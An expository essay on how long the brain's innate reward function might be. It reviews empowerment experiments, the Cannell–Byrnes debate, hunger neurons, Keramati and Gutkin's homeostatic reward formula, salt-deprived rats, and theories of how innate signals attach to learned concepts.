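The largest test so far used an online game, Little Alchemy 2. Players start with earth, fire, water and air and combine elements in pairs, which sometimes produces a new element. There are 720 elements to discover. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4.7 million combinations from 29,493 players. It measured an element's empowerment by how many others it could help to create. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one.

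Players preferred combinations that were likely to produce useful elements. In the model that best fitted their choices, the effect of empowerment was 0.38 and the effect of trying rarely used elements was 0.22. Players were also more likely to carry on after making an element with many uses. A smaller effect of empowerment (0.08) remained when the researchers compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures with failures, so players weren't only looking for combinations that worked.

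Brändle and colleagues then ran two smaller versions of the game with the same rules, one of which used scrambled pictures and nonsense names. The effect of empowerment was 0.30 among the 97 people who played with meaningful names and −0.05 among the 98 who played with nonsense names, although the second group still tended to try less-used elements. Players seem to have relied on what they already knew, such as that people make things and clouds bring rain. A newborn's situation is more like the nonsense version, so the result doesn't show that empowerment is part of the innate objective.

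*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compared people with artificial agents in a game resembling Minecraft. People who did better also had higher empowerment. Empowerment rose steadily as people played, while the variety of situations they encountered rose quickly and then levelled off. But players who progress in such a game get tools that make more actions possible, so we might see the same pattern in players who were aiming for something other than empowerment.

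People also differ in what they mean by control. In *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025) asked 71 people to choose between virtual rooms in which they would later try to collect a gold coin. The coin could appear in any of the eight cells around the edge of a 3 × 3 room. One room might have two actions that each always lead to a different cell, while another has two actions that each lead at random to one of two cells, with no cell shared between the actions. The chance of getting the coin is 1/4 in both rooms, and both have an empowerment of one bit under Klyubin and colleagues' formula. The second room lets you reach twice as many cells, but you can't be sure of reaching the one you want.

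Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz therefore added a number, ℓ, that sets how much certainty matters. Their formula was the best description of 50 participants and predicted more than 80% of their choices over 132 trials. About two thirds of the 50 preferred having more cells possibly within reach, and one third preferred certainty. Another 17 seemed to just count the available actions. All the participants were preparing to collect coins, so the experiment measured how people judge control when they have a use for it and didn't test whether they want it for its own sake.

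### Cannell's case for empowerment

Cannell thinks that the desire for control is innate and accounts for most human values. Like Marblestone, he thinks that reproduction is too distant to serve as the brain's own objective. He estimates that it comes around 10¹¹ steps of neural activity after birth. Power is useful for almost any distant goal, so evolution could have used empowerment as a substitute. Cannell argues that the desires for knowledge, status, wealth and fun follow from it. Curiosity follows too, because an agent that doesn't understand its own body or surroundings can't control them.

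He allows two main exceptions. Sexual attraction needs its own objective, since an animal that cared only about empowerment would never mate. So do empathy, love and altruism, which lead people to help their families and allies.

In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes agrees that someone who deliberately sought empowerment would do many of the things people do, such as staying healthy, making friends, learning skills and saving money. But he doesn't think an innate empowerment drive explains why people do them, because infants can't work out which actions will be empowering. Even an adult can't say whether carrying a lock pick is empowering without knowing where they will be that afternoon.

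Byrnes gives the example of newborn bats, which flap their arms constantly, while human babies don't. Flapping is useless to both at that age, and a bat that has never flown has no evidence that flapping will ever be useful. He infers that bats have an innate drive to flap, and that babies have innate drives to grasp, stand and walk. He acknowledges that he hasn't checked whether bats flap if they grow up away from other bats.

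Cannell replies that neither bats nor human babies have to work anything out. A baby animal that tries to control whatever it can will practise the movements its body allows. Bats have long arms built for flapping, while human babies have short ones better suited to flailing. He points out that simulated agents have learned to walk, run and hop by maximising approximations to empowerment. He also accepts that bats may have some innate wiring that predisposes them to flap.

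Both mechanisms could be at work. Byrnes notes that a learner with a general empowerment reward and a few specific rewards for standing or grasping should learn faster than one with the general reward alone. If so, we might expect evolution to have added the specific rewards. The case for them is weaker in humans than in animals that must move soon after birth, since babies usually take about a year to learn to walk.

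### When an approximation is a different objective

Byrnes's other main objection is that a set of drives that approximates empowerment is not an empowerment drive. Fear of heights usually protects a person's options, because a fall could kill them. But a visitor looking down through the glass floor of a viewing platform may be terrified even though looking down takes away none of their options. A quick temper may increase someone's power by discouraging others from crossing them, even if they get angry without thinking about their reputation. Byrnes adds that we could just as well describe fear of heights as an approximation to reproductive success, which wouldn't tell us how the brain produces the fear.

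This distinction affects the program's length. If people had an innate drive for empowerment as such, the formula might fit on one line. If they instead have a fear of heights, a temper and many other drives that tend to increase empowerment, the program must contain them all.

They disagree about which drives belong on that list. Cannell denies that the desire for status is innate. On his account, a baby learns to control its limbs, then discovers that its parents' thoughts and moods also affect what happens to it, so it tries to control those too. He thinks a general learning signal couldn't distinguish the position of an arm from the mood of a parent. Byrnes thinks this can't be the whole explanation, because some people care far more about status than others, and he believes genes account for part of the difference. Cannell answers that genes could do this indirectly, for instance by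 making some children more curious and others more interested in control.

Cannell also thinks that fun comes from gaining information and options. Byrnes's best evidence against this is that rats still play together after losing their cortex, where much of their learning would take place. Laughter also looks innate. Cannell's idea may still explain which activities people find fun, since people aren't born wanting to play chess.

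### The dispute over landscapes

Some evolutionary psychologists believe that people have an innate liking for the kinds of landscape our ancestors lived in. Young children from several countries, shown a standard set of photographs, tend to prefer savannahs with trees. Surveys of taste in paintings find that people in many countries like water, trees and animals, though one survey's researchers thought the pictures on Western calendars might explain this.

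Byrnes thinks an innate preference is likely because animals can't safely learn where to live by trial and error. An animal in the wrong place may starve, freeze or meet a predator before it has learned anything. He proposes that people enjoy scenes that score highly on some simple function F, which the superior colliculus calculates from what they see. He doesn't think the brain has an innate detector for trees or water. The supposed face detector in the superior colliculus responds to three dark blobs in a triangle, and F might be just as crude.

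Cannell thinks that people look at whatever gives them information, and that this explains nearly all of our taste in scenery. For example, a river changes with the light and weather and has places to explore. Byrnes objects that someone who has had the same view of a river for three years, with no boats or animals on it, learns practically nothing from another look. Cannell thinks they still learn something.

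Neither theory clearly predicts what people will hang on their walls. Byrnes doesn't know what F is, so almost any popular picture could fit his theory, including an abstract one. Cannell's theory is almost as flexible, because the value of information depends on what a person already knows and wants. Byrnes's theory would be easier to test if someone proposed a specific F, ideally one that would make people like a meaningless pattern as much as a picture of a savannah.

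Cannell and Byrnes disagree less about the total length of the innate objective than these arguments suggest, since Cannell called Byrnes's guess of thousands of lines reasonable. Cannell expects most of the innate complexity to be split about equally between sexual attraction and the social instincts behind altruism. So even if empowerment explained most of what people do, these two exceptions could take up nearly all of the objective's length.

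## Innate drives as a long list of specific rewards

Cannell treats sex and altruism as exceptions to an otherwise simple objective, while Byrnes thinks the innate reward function consists mostly of special cases. On his view, people avoid pain, like sugar and fear heights because evolution supplied a rule for each, and no single formula generates the rules.

### The learning and steering subsystems

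Byrnes divides the brain in two according to which parts learn from scratch. Such a part produces useless output at first and improves only with experience. The parts that do this, chiefly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, make up the *learning subsystem*, which takes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The rest is the *steering subsystem*, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits work without training, and some of them supply the rewards that the learning subsystem learns from. A squirrel and a person may have similar learning algorithms in their cortex, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts, while the person's may reward high social status. (Byrnes says that this is oversimplified.)

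*My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* describes the division as a compromise between two other views. *Evolved modularity*, which the psychologist Steven Pinker defends, is the view that evolution gave the brain separate algorithms for language, physics, social life and so on. Cannell's *universal learning machine* is the opposite view, that one general algorithm learns all of these. Byrnes thinks Cannell is roughly right about the cortex, but expects the hypothalamus and brainstem to contain many small parts, each with a specific job.

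He compares those parts to *business logic*, a programmers' term for code that implements particular real-world requirements. Tax software might need a rule that attaches a certain form to returns from Texas, and nobody could derive that rule from general principles of computing. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026), two biologists at the Broad Institute, give swallowing as an example. A circuit in the brainstem activates dozens of muscles in the right order, and it has to coordinate with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. They think the steering subsystem contains hundreds of such patterns.

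Byrnes expects a long list mainly because animals do many useful things they have had no chance to learn. Birds build nests without ever having seen one. Many solitary prey animals flee the smell of a predator they have never met, and learning to do so by trial and error would often kill them.

However, not all of this has to be in the reward function. Mice seem to have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, often a bird of prey, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. The mouse runs whether or not it is rewarded for it. Byrnes accepts that the steering subsystem does many things by itself, so a list of innate behaviours will be longer than the list of innate rewards.

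### What the hunger neurons do

One small group of neurons in the hypothalamus shows what the rules might look like. These neurons are known by two of the signalling molecules they make, neuropeptide Y (NPY) and agouti-related peptide (AgRP). According to *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* (Graebner, Iyer and Carter, 2015), they can detect the body's need for energy and produce hunger through their connections to other brain areas.

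*Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* lists some of the signals the neurons respond to, including leptin, a hormone from fat; ghrelin, a hormone the stomach releases when it is empty; low blood glucose; and taste. Fasting makes the neurons more active. *NPY mediates the rapid feeding and glucose metabolism regulatory functions* reports that their activity drops quickly, but temporarily, when the animal senses food. With learning, their activity also comes to drop when the animal has reason to expect food.

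When researchers activate AgRP neurons artificially, mice eat more, search harder for food and use less energy. If there is no food, the mice behave more repetitively and compulsively, according to *The Role of Glial Cells in Regulating Feeding Behavior*. The neurons also influence pain, insulin sensitivity, immune responses, bone density and the production of body heat. *Reciprocal activity of AgRP and POMC neurons governs coordinated control of feeding* adds that they affect stress hormones and the liver.

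Part of this could be written as follows:

```
need = low(leptin) + high(ghrelin) + low(glucose)
if food_is_coming: need = 0.2 * need

reward_from_eating = a * need
reward_from_pain   = -b * pain / (1 + need)

energy_use      = reduce(need)
stress_hormones = increase(need)
insulin_effect  = adjust(need)
```

The numbers and the exact form of each line are placeholders, but the example shows how much of the code concerns reward. The first two lines calculate how much the animal needs food. The next two use that need to change what is rewarding, on the assumption that hunger makes pain matter less. The last three regulate the body, and a fuller version would add lines for bone, immunity and the liver. So around half of this code belongs to the innate objective, and the rest would be necessary even in an animal that never learned anything.

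A few lines of code can also leave out much of the mechanism they depend on. For example, `food_is_coming` depends partly on what the animal has learned, so the hypothalamus must somehow get that information from the learning subsystem.

Groups of neurons don't necessarily each have their own block of code. Adult mice stop eating and starve if researchers destroy the neurons that make AgRP and NPY, but destroying the same neurons in newborn mice hardly changes feeding. Removing the genes for both AgRP and NPY has no obvious effect on feeding either. Other circuits can apparently take over if the loss happens early enough. These backup circuits make the brain more complicated, but they needn't lengthen the shortest program, which only has to calculate hunger once.

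### Where the estimate of thousands of lines comes from

Byrnes has guessed, with low confidence, that reasonably complete pseudocode for the human hypothalamus would be a few thousand lines long, and certainly not millions. He has also guessed that a full description of a human's reward function would take thousands of lines. Cannell called this second guess reasonable, but pointed out that thousands of lines would still be extremely simple compared with evolved modularity.

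The two guesses come from the same person and are about different things, so neither confirms the other. Much of the hypothalamus controls hormones and other bodily functions that are not rewards, while some of the reward function is in the brainstem.

The first guess rests largely on the hunger neurons. Byrnes examined their known inputs and outputs and found that most made sense as simple rules. He thinks the hypothalamus has many dozens of such groups, perhaps hundreds. At 15 lines each, 200 groups would need 3,000 lines. But the hunger neurons are unusually well studied, partly because of their relevance to obesity, and the groups not yet worked out could be harder to describe.

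Byrnes also points out that the genome has only about 25,000 genes with which to build the whole body. It has room for 300 lines or 30,000, so this is mainly an argument against millions. At 40 characters per line, two million lines would take up 80 megabytes, about as much as all the DNA that selection seems to constrain.

The bigger uncertainty is how much code the detectors need. If 100 of the rewards each needed their own 50-line detector, that would add 5,000 lines. The total could be far lower if most detectors are as crude as the supposed face detector that looks for three dark blobs, or if many rewards share detectors.

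We can't settle the number by listing emotions, either. Chen and Macosko mention pain, thirst, itch, nausea, loneliness and embarrassment, among others. Byrnes warns that innate circuits probably don't correspond one-to-one with English words. Embarrassment might come from several circuits, or from one that also contributes to shame and pride.

### What the variety of brain cells suggests

A less subjective approach is to count the kinds of neuron in each part of the brain. In 2023, several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain. They measured which genes were active in millions of individual cells and used a computer to group cells with similar gene activity. Zizhen Yao and colleagues at the Allen Institute sorted about four million cells into 5,322 clusters.

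Although the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, Chen and Macosko point out that the greatest variety of neuron types is in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum (a set of structures deep in the brain). Most of the small regions within the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own, whereas different areas of cortex mostly contain the same types in slightly different proportions.

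Chen and Macosko took the number of types in each region from one of the 2023 atlases and compared it with the number of neurons, which they took from an earlier atlas by the Blue Brain Project. They describe the relationship as a power law:

number of types = c × (number of neurons)ᵇ

On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with slope b. They report that b is below one in the learning subsystem and above one in the steering subsystem. If, for example, b were 0.2 in the learning subsystem and 1.2 in the steering subsystem, a region with ten times as many neurons would have 1.6 times as many types in the learning subsystem but 16 times as many in the steering subsystem.

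They attribute the difference to what each subsystem does. Evolution can enlarge a general-purpose learner by making more copies of the same parts, much as an engineer adds layers to a neural network without rewriting the code. But a new innate reaction needs new inputs, outputs and timing, so it may need new kinds of cells. They conclude that the steering subsystem acts as a complex reward function.

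The cell counts fit Byrnes's theory, but the paper is not an independent argument for it. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for helping with the writing. The match is also imperfect, because Byrnes groups the thalamus with the parts of the brain best understood as learning machinery, while Chen and Macosko list it among the most varied regions.

A larger problem is that a cell type can be specialised for something unrelated to reward, such as coordinating swallowing, controlling breathing or releasing hormones. The retina has dozens of types of neuron, many of which perform a particular computation on the image, but it is not a reward function. Some of the variety in the brainstem may also belong to sensory processing. This variety would count towards the length of the objective only if the results of the processing affected reward.

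Stimulation experiments are better evidence that some of these cells matter for reward. By activating particular groups of cells in rodents, researchers have produced thirst, itch, nausea, the need for air, or something like the effects of social isolation. Some people have felt despair or shame when doctors stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus. (Another patient experienced déjà vu, but this may have come from the learning subsystem, because the stimulation involved the fornix, a bundle of fibres that connects to the hippocampus.) These results show that specific drives can have specific cells, but they cover only a tiny fraction of the cell types in the atlases.

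The count also depends on how finely researchers divide the cells. Yao and colleagues arranged their 5,322 clusters into 1,201 larger groups, then 338, then 34, and no level is obviously right for estimating the length of a program. They found that neuron types in the lower part of the brain, which includes the hypothalamus, are more numerous but more alike than those in the upper part. A coarser grouping could therefore merge many hypothalamic types and narrow the gap with the cortex.

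The slope could also change if anatomists drew the boundaries between regions differently. Suppose we merge two regions of the same size, each with ten types. The merged region has twice as many neurons, but it still has only ten types if the two regions share all of them, and has 20 if they share none, as an exponent of one would predict.

Even with a perfect count of cell types, we would not know how to convert types into lines of code. We can't assume one line per type, which would give thousands of lines, because the hunger neurons seem to need several lines and a single behaviour such as swallowing may need several types. The atlases make it hard to believe that the steering subsystem is as uniform as the cortex, but they don't show how much of its variety the innate objective requires.

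### One formula for many bodily needs

A long list of drives might still have a short description if the drives follow a pattern. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose such a pattern for needs like food, water and warmth. The body has an ideal level, or set point, for each variable it regulates. The *drive* is a measure of how far the body is from all of its set points:

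D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the state of the body, hᵢ is the current level of variable i, and hᵢ* is its set point. The numbers n and m control how sharply the drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. If an outcome changes the body's state by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose that an animal regulates only food and water, with n = 4 and m = 2. It then eats enough to raise its food level by one unit:

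| Food deficit | Water deficit | Drive before eating | Drive after eating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 12.73 | 9.85 | 2.88 |

Food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and eating becomes unpleasant when the animal is full. In the last row, thirst makes food less rewarding even though the animal is as hungry as in the first row. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar competition in real animals. For example, hunger reduces sexual behaviour, and a calcium shortage reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

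These results depend on n and m. If both were 2, the drive would be straight-line distance and the reward would be 1 in each of the first two rows, so a starving animal would value food no more than a slightly hungry one does.

The formula could save many lines of code. With 20 regulated variables there are 190 pairs, and a programmer who wrote the drives separately might need a rule for how each pair interacts, whereas the formula covers them all. If we treated pain as a variable with a set point of zero, the formula would also explain why hunger makes pain matter less. Going from 0 to 2 units of pain gives a reward of −4 with no hunger, but only −0.85 with a food deficit of 3.

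But the formula would also make thirst reduce pain as much as an equal degree of hunger does, and make pain reduce the value of food. Separate rules wouldn't have to be so symmetrical. If experiments showed that hunger dulled pain much more than equally severe thirst did, the programmer would need to add an exception to the formula, or at least a weight for each variable.

Keramati and Gutkin also proved that an animal maximising this reward will keep its body as close as possible to its set points, provided that it cares less about later rewards than earlier ones. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the later values, the total discounted reward is

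D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where γ again makes later rewards count for less. For example, a hungry animal might go straight from a drive of 9 to 4 and then 0, or get hungrier first and go from 9 to 16 and then 0. With γ at 0.9, the total reward is 8.6 for the first route and 7.4 for the second. If γ were 1, both totals would be 9, and the animal would have no reason to avoid the detour.

### What the formula takes for granted

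The two equations fit on two lines and replace the rules for combining needs, but they still require a list of variables, a set point for each, and sensors to measure them. The hunger neurons' responses to leptin, ghrelin and glucose would be part of that machinery.

It must also predict what food will do to the body before the body has absorbed it. Dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food immediately, long before digestion. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty animals learned to press a key for water in their mouths but not for water that went straight into their stomachs, although both relieved their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin therefore replace K in the reward formula with K̂, an estimate based on taste and other sensations in the mouth. Animals may learn some of these estimates, but the innate ones lengthen the program.

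An inaccurate estimate could explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no calories. For foods that people go on eating when they are full, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

In an animal that regulates only food, again with n = 4 and m = 2, a bonus of 2 for a one-unit snack has the same effect as raising the set point by one unit, so the animal overeats. The bonus, T, might reflect a general liking for sugar and fat, which would take only a line or two to specify. But if different foods need different bonuses for innate reasons, the formula starts to become a list of specific rewards again.

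Many drives don't fit the formula. Keramati and Gutkin say that it covers only rewards with a corresponding regulated variable, and that extending it to social rewards and novelty remains a challenge. The formula also doesn't explain why a parent would risk its life for its young. Fear of heights and sexual attraction to particular features would need their own rules too. We could invent a set point for each, but the program would still need to recognise a cliff, for example, so it would be no shorter.

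The formula may fit the need for company better, because people seem to need more company after time alone and can also have too much. But something innate would still have to measure how much company a person has had. The formula is therefore most useful for hunger, thirst, temperature and similar needs, which may already be among the easier drives to write down.

### The salt-deprived rats

Salt is a useful test of the formula because the same taste can be either unpleasant or attractive. In 2013, the psychologists Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a metal lever appeared, extremely salty water would soon be squirted into their mouths. The rats disliked the water and learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made them severely short of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled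 it, even though they had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium.

They couldn't have learned from experience that salt would help. There must be some innate connection between a shortage of sodium and the taste of salt.

Keramati and Gutkin's formula uses the same rule for disliking salt and craving it, and only the rat's sodium level differs. Suppose that sodium is the only variable, n is 4 and m is 2, and a squirt of salty water adds two units of sodium. A rat already at its set point gets a reward of 0 − 4 = −4. If the same rat is three units short, the reward is 9 − 1 = 8.

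However, the formula alone doesn't explain why the rats approached the lever. A simple temporal-difference learner would have stored a negative value for the lever and kept avoiding it until it tasted salt again. It would explain the rats' behavior if they remembered that the lever predicted salt, then valued the salt according to their current needs. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their model that works this way. This version changes the learning system, so it doesn't require a longer reward function.

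Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already suggested a different explanation. In their model, a factor κ adjusts the value of a cue to the animal's current state. For most changes, such as becoming hungrier, the model multiplies the learned reward by κ. But multiplying by a positive κ can't make a negative value positive, so for salt the model adds log κ instead. If the learned value is −1.3 and κ is 10, multiplication gives −13 and addition gives about 1.0. The model can describe the reversal, but it needs a way to set κ for salt when sodium is low and a way to choose between the two versions of the rule. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the change of sign comes from the set point.

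Recordings from dopamine neurons also show the reversal. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that salty water normally reduced the neurons' activity in rats, but after sodium depletion it produced larger bursts than sugar water had. The researchers know of no other food that can be either punishing or rewarding depending on the state of the body, so salt demonstrates the formula well but may be unrepresentative. The sign also changes for temperature. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* notes that warmth is more rewarding when we are cold and coolness when we are hot.

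*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) fitted the formula to the behaviour of sodium-depleted rats. When real rats could choose between sodium and potassium solutions, only about 10% of what they drank was potassium. After the researchers adjusted their simulated rats to match this, the simulations also reproduced the way dopamine responses to sodium grow with deprivation and shrink as the need is met. But the model had only one bodily variable and several adjustable numbers, so the study tested whether the formula works for sodium, not whether it can combine sodium with hunger, thirst and everything else.

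The simulated rats also needed an innate starting estimate of what salt would do for them, because real rats' dopamine neurons respond to the first taste. This estimate seems to depend on a fairly crude detector. Sodium-depleted rats like lithium chloride, which does nothing for their sodium shortage, as much as sodium chloride, because the taste fibres that respond to sodium also respond to lithium. A drug that blocks sodium channels on the tongue abolishes the dopamine response.

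The innate rule is therefore closer to "when sodium is low, reward whatever activates these taste fibres" than to "restore sodium". It could be very short, because the tongue and the sensors for sodium already do the detecting. But rats can't have evolved a rule about Robinson and Berridge's metal lever, so they had to connect something they had learned in the laboratory to an innate response they had never used.

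## How simple innate signals could attach to learned concepts

The salt-deprived rats connected a lever to an innate need, but salt has a taste, which nerves signal to a fixed place in the brainstem. Friendship, status and shame are harder to explain because no sense organ detects them. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described such desires as a mystery. He could imagine genes connecting dopamine neurons to a smell sensor, so that an animal seeks out food. But judging how other people see us takes a large part of the brain, and he knew of no good explanation for how genes could make us care about that judgment. Yet people very reliably care how others see them, and he thinks this desire evolved quickly.

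### Concepts without a fixed address

Suppose we wanted to write the part of the innate program that makes people ashamed when someone important thinks badly of them. If we knew which neuron would come to represent that thought, one line would be enough:

```
if active(neuron_387294): feel_shame()
```

We can't write this line in advance because, as with faces, the cortex has to learn the concept first, and the neurons it uses will differ from person to person. Byrnes calls this a *symbol grounding problem*, because the innate circuits need some way to detect what the cortex's learned symbols stand for.

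Finding the right area of the cortex wouldn't be enough to attach an innate signal to a particular learned concept. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes compares hearing that Xiu thinks you're cute with hearing that Fang does. The two thoughts combine the same kinds of information but can produce very different feelings.

Sutskever's one guess was that genes might attach reward to activity at a particular location in the brain, since brain areas are in roughly the same places in most people. He rejected the idea because surgeons sometimes remove half of a child's brain, and the missing areas then develop in the other half. Patel added that other senses take over the visual cortex in people born blind, and that he would be surprised if those people didn't want others to like them.

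### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Marblestone thinks Byrnes has essentially answered Sutskever's question. In his own interview with Patel, he explained the answer with a spider:

1. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to something small, dark and high-contrast that is moving quickly towards the body. The person flinches, and the reward function counts the flinch as bad.
2. Certain neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem are active during every flinch. Genes determine where these neurons are, so other circuits can connect to them.
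3. Another group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, receives signals from the cortex. It learns to predict the flinch from what the cortex was doing just before.
4. The cortex has meanwhile learned what spiders are. Its spider neurons are active when the person sees a spider, reads about one or hears the word. The predictor comes to rely on those neurons, so it fires when someone says "There's a spider on your back".

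A simple predictor could work like this:

p = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Δwᵢ = η(y − p)xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activity of one input from the cortex, wᵢ is its weight, p is the predicted chance of a flinch, and η is a small step size. The label y is 1 if the detector fired and 0 if it didn't. The neurons that represent the kitchen are active when a spider runs across the kitchen floor, but they are also active on hundreds of evenings without spiders, so their weights fall back towards zero. Genes have to supply y and the learning rule, but they don't have to specify which inputs matter.

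The predictor can become more accurate than the detector that trains it. Suppose the detector responds to 60% of spiders and 5% of blowing leaves. If the cortex can tell spiders from leaves, the predictor's output, p, will settle near 0.6 for spiders and 0.05 for leaves. A circuit that reacts whenever p is above 0.3 will then react to every spider the cortex recognises, and to no leaves.

The prediction must also be able to trigger the reaction by itself, or the word "spider" could not frighten anyone. But if the brain treated every such reaction as proof that the prediction was right, the predictor would never unlearn false alarms. Byrnes therefore proposes that the innate circuits sometimes follow the predictor and sometimes override it using sensory input they receive directly.

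The predictor could also learn the wrong thing. Someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears might learn to flinch at the thought of her. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents this by forcing the person's attention onto the spider, and by switching off the predictor's learning while the person is only imagining things.

All the predictors could share one learning rule, so each new one might add only a line to the program, to specify where its label comes from. Marblestone expects predictors for many innate variables, including whether we are about to taste salt. A salt predictor would explain why the rats approached the lever: the lever made it fire, and circuits that detect low sodium treated this as good news. (Keramati and Gutkin's model can explain the same behaviour without a separate predictor.)

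### Thought assessors and proxy matching

Byrnes calls these predictors *thought assessors* because they respond to any thought in the cortex, whether of a sight, a memory or a plan. He suggests that the brain has hundreds or thousands of them. Even at one line each, thousands of them would take up much of his estimate for the whole reward function.

Cannell has a similar theory, which he calls *correlation-guided proxy matching*. He proposes that the brainstem has crude versions, or proxies, of concepts that the cortex usually develops. Once the cortex develops one of these concepts, it and the proxy tend to be active at the same time, and this correlation helps match the innate circuit to the learned concept. According to *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, he thinks this is why the brainstem has its own sensory systems, even though people rely on the cortex to perceive the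 world. For sexual attraction, he imagines crude detectors for human shapes and for symmetry.

Byrnes thinks Cannell's theory is very much on the right track. The main difference is that Cannell's theory matches the innate signal to a concept, while Byrnes's matches it to a prediction of a reaction. In Cannell's theory, a crude face detector finds the cortex's face neurons, which then gradually take over its role. In Byrnes's, a thought assessor predicts the reaction using any mixture of concepts that helps, such as spiders, centipedes and a particular corner of the basement, so the cortex doesn't have to develop a counterpart for each innate detector.

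### Crude cues that could start richer learning

In 1991, Mark Johnson and colleagues found that babies less than an hour old turned their heads and eyes further to follow a moving picture of a face than to follow a scrambled version of it. This preference for faces faded in the second month. The timing fits the idea that a crude cue directs babies' attention to faces until the cortex can recognise them, but it doesn't prove that the cue trains the cortex.

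Imprinting is closer to a complete example. Baby geese learn to follow an object they see about 13 to 16 hours after hatching, which is normally their mother but can be a person, a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that during those hours, a crude detector labels whatever looks roughly like a mother, and a thought assessor learns its appearance. The learning then stops, and the goose keeps following whatever the thought assessor recognises, so the innate program doesn't need a description of any particular goose.

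Experiments on chicks suggest that the crude preference and the learned one depend on different circuits. In the 1980s, Gabriel Horn and colleagues found that damage to part of the forebrain stopped chicks from learning to prefer an object such as a box, but not from preferring a stuffed hen.

The mouse's detector for looming shapes overhead is weaker evidence for this kind of learning, because the mouse doesn't have to learn to run away from them. The detector could also train a predictor, such as one that recognises places where hawks hunt, but the escape response doesn't show that it does.

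Ullman, Harari and Dorfman's 2012 model of hand recognition shows that a crude cue can be enough for learning a much richer concept. The model had a built-in detector for "mover" events, in which one thing makes another move, and it learned to recognize hands better from these events than from the other cues the researchers tried.

The model also used mover events to learn about gaze. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so when a mover event occurred, the model took the direction from the person's face to the hand as a label for where the person was looking. It then learned to estimate gaze direction from the face alone. A mover detector might take a few dozen lines of code, and the model used it to learn both concepts. However, unlike hands and gaze, being cheated or having high status often isn't visible.

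### The case that genes can't reach such concepts

In his 2022 essay *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that genes can't directly link innate signals to learned concepts. He accepts that genes could build a detector for cute faces, because it could connect to cells in the retina, which are in predictable places. But he doesn't think genes could specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, family, cheating on a partner, or another person's status.

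Turner and Pope think that our values develop from a few fairly simple rewards, general learning rules and experience, an account they called *shard theory*. People might come to fear death without any innate circuit for it, because death would prevent nearly everything else they want. A defender of this view points out that he would hate his arm to turn into a balloon animal, though evolution can't have prepared him for that. Also, children often have to learn from adults that death isn't just a long sleep.

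Turner considered whether genes specify a concept's location relative to other concepts. He rejected this idea for much the same reason as Patel: people born blind have a differently organised cortex but still care about others. He put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at less than 4%, raised it to 8% after a discussion, and then lowered it to 3%, partly because of old research on chicks. The biologist Zing-Yang Kuo had traced the pecking that chicks do soon after hatching, which looks innate, back to movements the embryo makes inside the egg.

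Psychologists have a similar debate about social norms. The dominant theory is that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for social rules. Heyes argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that cultural evolution explains the evidence better.

### Replies to Turner and Pope

Cannell replied that evolution has had to solve this problem many times, and that proxy matching is its general solution. He argues that animals make the mistakes we would expect from crude proxies. For example, chicks imprint on people, and humans are attracted to drawings of human bodies. Siblings who grow up apart can be attracted to each other, apparently because the innate cue for avoiding incest is familiarity in childhood.

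Turner doesn't dispute imprinting, but says it relies on things an animal can see or hear. He asked what crude cue could pick out "someone is cheating me" reliably enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats, and every candidate he could think of seemed implausible. Cannell's closest answer concerns jealousy, which he thinks could develop in two stages. Attraction first attaches to a particular person. Innate detectors for smiles, laughter, touching and eye contact then help identify when that person is attracted to someone else. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

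Another critic suggested that genes could encode a few rough examples of a concept. To connect a reward to trees, for instance, they could specify about ten crude images of trees and connect the reward to whichever neurons responded most strongly to all of them. Turner agrees that this is possible in principle but expects most such schemes to fail in practice.

Others argued that Turner had overlooked the body. Long before the cortex evolved, animals had circuits that regulated hunger, fear and mating. The cortex learns to predict the signals from those circuits, so its concept of an armed stranger would become connected to fear without any mechanism having to search for that concept. Turner conceded that he should have discussed this, but he knows of no evidence that this process gives genes access to abstract concepts.

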